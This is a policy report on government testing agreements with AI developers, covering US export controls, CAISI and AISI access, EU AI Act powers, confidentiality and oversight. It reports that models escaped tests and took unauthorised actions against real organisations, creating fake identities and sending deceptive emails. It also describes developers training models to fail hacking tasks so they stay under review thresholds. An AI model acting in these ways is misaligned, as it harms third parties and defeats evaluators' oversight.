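The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

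Lawyers doubted that the power covered most users of the models. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who only reads a model's answers never sees its weights or source code, so the developer has probably released nothing. It adds that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face but thought it fit the weights most clearly, which would give the government a firmer basis for controlling copies of a model than for controlling chat access.

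Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their questions included whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily and whether they had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a later hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, said that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew them a week later.

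#### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

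Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Although the company no longer needed a licence, it restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access. The government therefore kept some say over who received Mythos 5 after the formal controls ended.

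When the controls ended, Anthropic also published four commitments to the government. It promised to:

- give officials expanded access to important new models, and their safeguards, before release;
- notify officials quickly of serious ways around those safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared industry standard.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Its announcement includes no promise from the government about who may see the models or what agencies may do with them. The two sides may have agreed such terms privately, but the published terms cover only what the developer will provide.

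#### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

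OpenAI agreed, and announced the limited release on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company said it had accepted a short-term step as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

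### Are terms agreed under pressure voluntary?

Testing remains legally voluntary. Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A second article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created such a requirement by order without a statute to support it. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export powers. The June letter therefore did not contradict the order's text, though it may have gone against its spirit.

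Several critics say that developers now need permission in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had argued the same earlier in an article for the Center for American Progress, saying that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one, because the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every later model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached a similar conclusion.

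The events support only part of this argument. Anthropic had signed a testing agreement and shared a model, so the government wasn't punishing it for refusing to do either. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also date from May, before the controls. OpenAI's case is better evidence of pressure, because the company publicly objected to the process but followed it anyway, two weeks after a competitor had lost its two newest products overnight. OpenAI nonetheless described its decision as voluntary (Fortune, 2026).

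A developer would find it hard to escape a contract by claiming economic duress. US courts can set aside an agreement if one side's wrongful acts left the other no reasonable alternative, but a threat to use a lawful power usually isn't wrongful. The developer would first have to show that the export controls were unlawful, probably while asking the same department to approve its next model. Duress also matters less for a non-binding framework, because the framework imposes no legal duties that the developer would need to escape.

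Pressure has more effect on what the terms contain. Ordinarily, a developer that dislikes a confidentiality clause can refuse to hand over the model until the government improves the clause. That threat is less convincing if the government might respond by imposing a licence requirement with 90 minutes' notice. Ropes & Gray had warned that companies that stay out of the scheme may face informal pressure, and said the details of the intellectual property protections were still open to negotiation. After June, developers had to negotiate those details with a government that had shown it could stop their sales.

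### When a developer withholds a model

A developer's main leverage is access to its next model. If an evaluator leaks a document, the developer can refuse to provide anything further, without going to court or proving a loss. But it can't get back what it has already shared, and by refusing it gives up free testing by specialists. The threat works best against an evaluator that can't retaliate, such as AISI.

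Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI beforehand. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described it as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Comparable US organisations got access. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic doesn't promise access, so the company broke no published term.

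Anthropic gave no public explanation, and every reason suggested so far remains unconfirmed.

- **A request from Washington.** The Trump administration's reported request that developers keep new models from AISI, which it later reversed, would explain the decision well, but the public accounts don't confirm that it covered Mythos 5.1.
- **Protectionism.** According to the Financial Times, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. That was their interpretation, and they offered no evidence of the company's motives.
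- **A launch limited to the United States.** Oral (2026), in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, reported that only selected US organisations could use the model for the time being. This describes who had access but doesn't explain why Anthropic made no exception for a government tester.
- **British regulation.** TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a lawyer, Preston Byrne, who blamed Britain's rules on online speech. Nothing else in the reporting supports this.

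AISI had also recently published findings about unauthorised actions by AI agents running on Mythos 5. None of these reports gives those findings as the reason Anthropic withheld the model, or suggests that AISI leaked anything or broke an agreement. The episode shows that a developer can withhold a model, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so to enforce an agreement.

Observers disagreed about what the decision meant for AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If Brundage is right, a developer that left AISI out also lost some of the best testing available. The British government pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra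 only a week earlier, which suggested a single decision rather than a general policy.

That reassurance looked weaker by late September, when, according to reports that Kelly relayed, OpenAI was also withholding new models and Anthropic had refused for the second time in a month. Unlike the European Commission under EU law, AISI has no power to demand a model or fine a developer, so it could do little but ask again. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

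## How do the terms change when the law compels access?

The European Union already has the kind of law Newton-Rex wants. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has held these powers only since 2 August 2026. There is little evidence yet of how they work in practice, but the terms are public.

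### Documents first, then the model

The European Commission normally starts with documents. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may ask for the technical documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what the lawyers send.

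The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do so if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ties the second ground to a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Office. But the article's wording is "in particular following" such an alert, so the Office could probably act without one.

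Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission issued detailed rules in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may now include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. None of the four published memoranda provides for access nearly this broad.

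Each access decision must specify the components, the technical means and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for the test. The developer also may not impose constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. A model that refuses every question about weapons arguably has such a constraint, and the Commission could use this rule to demand a helpful-only version. But the regulation doesn't mention helpful-only models, and it is unclear whether a developer without one would have to make it.

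The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This protects secret test questions but removes one of the developer's main ways of noticing that someone is using an evaluator's stolen login. A negotiated agreement could keep only the questions out of the developer's log. The Commission could limit its demand in the same way, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

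#### Does the power reach unreleased models?

Evaluation agreements are valuable largely because they cover models before release. It is much less certain that the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act after its July amendments. A commercial model awaiting launch wouldn't fit that description, but the Act also has a broader exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that the broader exemption rules out a compulsory pre-release test.

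The Commission can point to two provisions that suggest it has some role before a launch, though neither clearly gives it a right to test. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and they may learn this before release. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market, as an urgent interim measure, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

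### Who may receive a developer's secrets?

Article 78 sets the basic duty of confidentiality. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request "only data that is strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Commission obtained weights to measure a model's hacking ability, it would therefore have to delete them after the evaluation and any resulting proceedings, rather than keep them for an unrelated project.

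Article 78 refers to an exception in EU trade secret law that protects people who disclose a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. It also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article doesn't require the developer's consent for these exchanges, though a developer could insist on it in an agreement.

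More people may see the secrets if the Commission moves towards a fine, because the company facing it has a right to see the evidence. If the Commission's file on one developer contains a rival's account of the same weakness, the accused developer gets a copy with the business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full version if the Commission knows their names in advance and they accept its terms of disclosure. They can't show the full version to their client or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

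The Commission can set a deadline for the rival to identify and justify each secret, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the rival misses it. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest". It must first give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret. Anyone who supplied documents voluntarily is taken to have agreed to the accused company's access under these rules. An outside evaluator that had promised secrecy to a developer would need to check that promise before volunteering a report to the Commission.

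### How does the Commission vet outside experts?

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also check at least the previous 12 months for contracts between the expert and any developer, including the one under test. Each expert declares any interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

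Experts must also promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols, which the Commission assesses before it appoints them. Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty binds them to professional secrecy even after their duties end. The regulation doesn't specify a level of security clearance, a limit on how many experts may see the weights, or a minimum standard for their computers.

A developer may send the Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or qualifications, but it can't veto the appointment. The objection is a ground for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. In a voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse to continue until the evaluator replaces a person it objects to.

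If a lawyer or expert who saw the full file joins the accused company or another in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must report it promptly and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. The regulation has no equivalent rule for an expert who tested the model and then joined a competitor. That expert would still be bound by professional secrecy, but nobody would have to tell the developer about the new job.

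### Fines and remedies

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

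The article is less clear about continuing refusals. Its rules for setting the amount mention "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow with each day of delay, but its opening sentence authorises only fines. A developer could argue that the Commission has no power to impose daily penalties.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Investigative steps restart that period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision demanding access, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

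A developer can also claim compensation if the Commission leaks its secrets. The EU's founding treaty requires the Union to compensate people for damage its institutions cause, though the developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable to Stanley Adams, who had secretly given it documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had passed on copies that helped the company identify him, and had failed to warn him that he risked arrest. The court halved the compensation because Adams had not done enough to protect himself. The case concerned an informant's identity, but it shows that the Commission can be liable for mishandling confidential material.

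### The statute and an agreement compared

The table compares the AI Act with a typical evaluation agreement. Most agreements are unpublished, so the last column relies on common contract practice and the few public terms.

| Question | EU AI Act | Evaluation agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms? | EU legislators, with details from the Commission | The developer and the evaluator |
| Can the public read them? | Yes, though not necessarily each demand for access | Usually not |
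| Who may receive secrets? | The Commission, its experts and, under conditions, foreign regulators and another company's outside advisers | Whoever the agreement names |
| How are experts vetted? | Published independence criteria and a security assessment; no veto for the developer | As agreed, possibly with named testers and a right to object |
| What remedy exists? | Fines for the developer; court review and damages claims against the EU | A contract claim if the terms are binding; otherwise mainly withdrawal |

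A good contract would still be more precise on several points. "Access to model weights" could mean receiving a copy or inspecting the weights on the developer's premises, and the regulation leaves this to be settled in each decision. The duty to delete data has no fixed deadline. These articles don't require the Commission to warn the developer within 24 hours if an expert loses a laptop. They also don't require the AI Office to tell the developer promptly about a vulnerability it finds, although officials would have good reason to do so. Nor do they specify who owns new testing tools or who may publish the results.

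### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU. The document was titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. A company may decline to answer such a request under competition law, but a developer that ignores a request under the AI Act can be fined. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies.

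The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their security.

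*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, on 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No public report shows that it has yet used Article 92 to test a model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because the incidents happened during testing. The Commission's case may rest on the argument that the companies failed to assess risks from their internal research.

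Virkkunen said the requests also addressed "external evaluation". Questions on that subject could cover the evaluation agreements themselves. If the Commission legally demanded CAISI's findings from Anthropic, a typical confidentiality clause would let the company provide them after notifying CAISI. But the company couldn't hand over classified US information, even if the EU threatened to penalize it. There is no sign that the Commission has asked for such findings, but a developer that works with both governments should decide in advance how it would respond.

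### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, compel developers to report to officials. Neither gives the state a general right to test a model, so they give officials fewer secrets to protect than the EU law does.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Normally every three months, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if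 it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The exemption covers the whole report, so officials don't have to show that releasing a particular sentence would do harm. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the public gets an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

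New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires developers to publish documents, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, and to file incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California requires it to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. If "third-party evaluators" includes government bodies, the public would learn that CAISI had tested a model, but not what CAISI had promised to keep secret.

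### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law that compels developers to submit models for testing. The most far-reaching proposal of 2025 was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to supply code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the system anyway.

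The Great American AI Act, which would also give testing a basis in statute, was released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the wording has no legal force. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The wording on confidentiality would matter more in a compulsory scheme than in a voluntary one, because a developer couldn't protect itself by withholding its model. If a testing law required developers to hand over weights but openly allowed officials to disclose them, a developer would probably have no claim under *Monsanto*, and so would have less protection than a written agreement could give it now.

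Congress could also protect developers' information more strongly than an agreement can, by covering it under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. A statute enacted since 2009 must cite that exemption to have this effect. A broad clause would shield test results as well as trade secrets, so the drafters would need to specify which findings officials must publish.

### Compulsion or agreement?

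The main advantage of a statute is that the developer can't simply withdraw. AISI had no recourse when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from it, whereas a developer that refuses to give the Commission lawful access can be fined. Public rules also apply equally to a small company with no bargaining power and to the three companies that helped edit the voluntary US framework. They protect developers too, because a government can't quietly make the rules worse.

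But legal power doesn't guarantee early or expert testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026). Article 92 gives its powers to the AI Office and the Commission, not to ENISA, so the delay wasn't an enforcement failure, but it does show that much of the EU government still depends on developers' goodwill. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Article 92 powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

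Agreements have produced more testing than legal powers so far, though CAISI started two years before the EU's powers took effect. Testers working under agreements have received things that an investigator might not know to request, such as Anthropic's list of weaknesses in its safeguards. A developer is likely to be more guarded with a regulator that can use such a list as evidence for a fine. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and that access alone doesn't oblige them to disclose those decisions.

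Agreements are also easier to change, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. The Commission added weights to its list of possible forms of access through an implementing regulation, without amending the Act. The US government can renegotiate its agreements quickly partly because no outsider has to see the result. After the export controls of June 2026, it is also harder to assume that American developers cooperate only because they want to.

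The rules that protect people outside the agreement, or that a weaker party couldn't negotiate, belong in a statute. These rules cover who may receive secrets, what officials must publish, how they vet testers and what happens after a leak. The model version, test questions and computers change with every evaluation, so those choices are better left to the parties. The CRADA statute already divides the work in roughly this way. Congress wrote the ban on disclosing a partner's trade secrets, and the laboratory and the company write the research plan.

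## Who can check what governments and companies do under these agreements?

Outsiders can judge how well these terms work only if someone reports what happened under them, whether the terms come from a statute or a contract. The simplest evidence would be the evaluators' test results, but in the United States the public can read very few of them.

### What evaluators publish

On 5 May 2026, NIST reported a count of more than 40 evaluations. By then its AI office had published at least five reports on particular models. Two of these, from late 2024, described joint tests with AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out within about a month of the model's launch, so the 2024 agreements evidently allowed publication, at least with the developer's consent.

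The other three reports covered Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that several DeepSeek models lagged behind American models in performance and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Moonshot AI's model the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

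The share of evaluations with a public report is probably lower than the one in eight implied by five reports for 40 evaluations. Judging by its wording, NIST counted only evaluations under its agreements with developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have one. If only the two reports on American models count, the public can read about less than 5% of the evaluations.

An innocent explanation for the number of reports on Chinese models is that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so CAISI can test the models without asking permission or promising secrecy. There is also political demand for such reports. In a June letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Still, the public has learned more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the American models CAISI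 rates as more capable.

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The halt wasn't complete, because in July CAISI and AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Moonshot model. In November the renamed centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using a model, for example to make a weapon. Such a guide helps other testers, but the public can't learn from it what CAISI found in any company's model.

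AISI publishes more than CAISI, including results for American models that most people can't use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises in AISI's tests, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These figures let outsiders compare models without seeing the test questions. AISI has also published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

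The British government is less open about which models AISI receives. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Secrecy protects a developer's launch plans, but the question was about models already released. Not confirming access also makes it easier for a developer to stop cooperating without the public noticing.

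Much of the remaining information comes from developers' system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none by CAISI. Anthropic says the US government also tested Fable's safeguards before launch. CAISI may have found nothing new, its findings may be confidential, or the company may have left them out. Readers can't tell which, because the developer chooses what goes into the card.

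### The case for secrecy

Publishing an exact threshold makes it easier to game. Suppose a government reviews every model that completes at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that knows the figure could stop training at 58%, or train the model to fail a few tasks. Published test questions would also lose value because developers could game them.

Attackers could also learn from what evaluators publish. If a report details a way past a model's safeguards, attackers could use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, asked for publication only "to the extent possible" and warned that adversaries might steal American technology.

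Some developers might share less with an evaluator that publishes embarrassing results, although there is no evidence that this is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it sees value in a stronger public evaluator.

The British government relies on the commercial and security arguments. The White House's cyber office did the same in October, when it withheld the framework and the records naming trusted partners.

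### The case against secrecy

Under the American arrangements, officials help decide who gets a model early, and they have influenced when the public gets it. If the criteria are secret, a company that waits longer than its rival can't tell whether the reason was its model or its politics. Political motives are plausible, because in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could also be softened to please the industry. None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has.

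Secret rules can also favour the companies that have read them. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some open-weight companies don't know whether they could submit a model at all, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But a company outside the scheme avoids the cost and delay of a review, and smaller laboratories can't tell whether joining would be worthwhile without seeing the rules.

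On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions. They also argued that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules.

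The critics want different things from publication. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the signers, fears that the secret process will become more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable rules, and compares secret AI standards to bank regulation in which outside auditors don't know what counts as a violation. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat co-sponsoring an AI oversight bill, wants a civilian agency in charge, one whose work people can question.

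Secrecy can also hide evaluators' own mistakes. AISI disclosed that during its cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. AISI is now building network controls and live monitoring, and its disclosure warned other evaluators of the same danger. If AISI had agreed to treat everything on the test account as confidential, it might have needed the developers' consent to tell anyone.

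Weapons testing offers a comparison. In 1986 Congress gave an independent Pentagon office responsibility for live-fire tests after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured vehicle. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the loss of that office's public reports. The office had published for years, even though the Pentagon, too, had good reasons to hide weaknesses in its weapons.

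### Which terms need protection?

Most of the arguments for secrecy apply to only part of an agreement. The argument about gaming is particularly weak for the framework as a whole, because the large developers have already read it and can exploit it even if it is hidden from everyone else. It is stronger for the NSA's classified threshold, as long as the developers don't know what the threshold is.

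| Part of an agreement | Best reason to keep it secret | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and test questions | Developers could train a model to pass | The subjects of the tests and who sets the threshold |
| Safeguard designs and unfixed flaws | Attackers and rivals could use them | The general type of flaw, after a fix |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves could target their accounts | The criteria for choosing partners |
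| Insider-risk controls | A thief could plan around them | The duties to vet staff, keep logs and report leaks |
| Limits on agencies' use of a model | They could reveal intelligence operations | The general rule, with any classified exceptions in an annex |
| Ownership, duration and exit clauses | Developers want to protect their bargaining position | Almost all of the standard wording |

The last two rows matter most for checking the government. The public would learn a lot about what "testing" means from a clause that lets the NSA use a test model for other work, while an attacker would learn little about how to break in.

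### Checks that don't require publication

#### Congress

A congressional committee can read secret documents in a closed session and subpoena an agency that refuses to provide them. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a committee is less likely to press an administration of the same party.

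Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports. He set a deadline of 1 September, but a minority member can't compel an answer alone. Most of the letter concerned Chinese models and CAISI's leadership. He didn't ask for the agreements or for any limits on what agencies may do with a model.

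Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, to review these agreements. In June that office warned that the Pentagon's rush to field new weapons would outpace its testers' ability to catch problems, according to Defense News. A similar audit of CAISI could examine, without revealing any test questions, whether it has enough staff and keeps its promises to developers.

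#### Inspectors general and courts

An inspector general is an internal watchdog who can demand an agency's records and report to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could compare CAISI's agreements with its access logs and check whether CAISI deleted what it promised to. The NSA also has an inspector general, but the Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests. If they do, they must tell Congress. No inspector general appears to have published a review of these agreements.

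The White House has no inspector general, and its staff led much of the work on the framework. If CAISI now reports informally to a White House office, the Commerce Department's inspector general could still question CAISI but would have little power over the people giving it instructions. Inspectors general also serve under the president. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials.

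Courts can order the government to explain itself, as in the Protect Democracy case, but only after someone sues. A developer whose secrets leaked could sue under the relevant clause, but might hesitate if it needed the same government's cooperation for its next launch. People harmed by a model that an agency tested badly aren't parties to the agreement and would struggle to enforce it.

#### Independent auditors and the Joint Commitment

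On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls on their models and have independent auditors assess them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The four-point plan also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to review internal reports on those controls. Trump called the plan "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

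Companies had already committed to internal and external red-teaming of their models in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The 2026 plan adds an audit of the company's controls and gives directors a specific job. An auditor could check whether a company tells CAISI about serious flaws or lets too many employees access an unreleased model's weights. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the plan as a path towards self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered.

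The commitment adds almost nothing to the checks on government. An auditor hired by OpenAI would have no right to read the NSA's logs or find out whether an agency had used a test model to attack a foreign network. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, isn't among the six signers. The reported terms don't require anyone to publish the audits, so the audits may become another set of documents that only companies can read.

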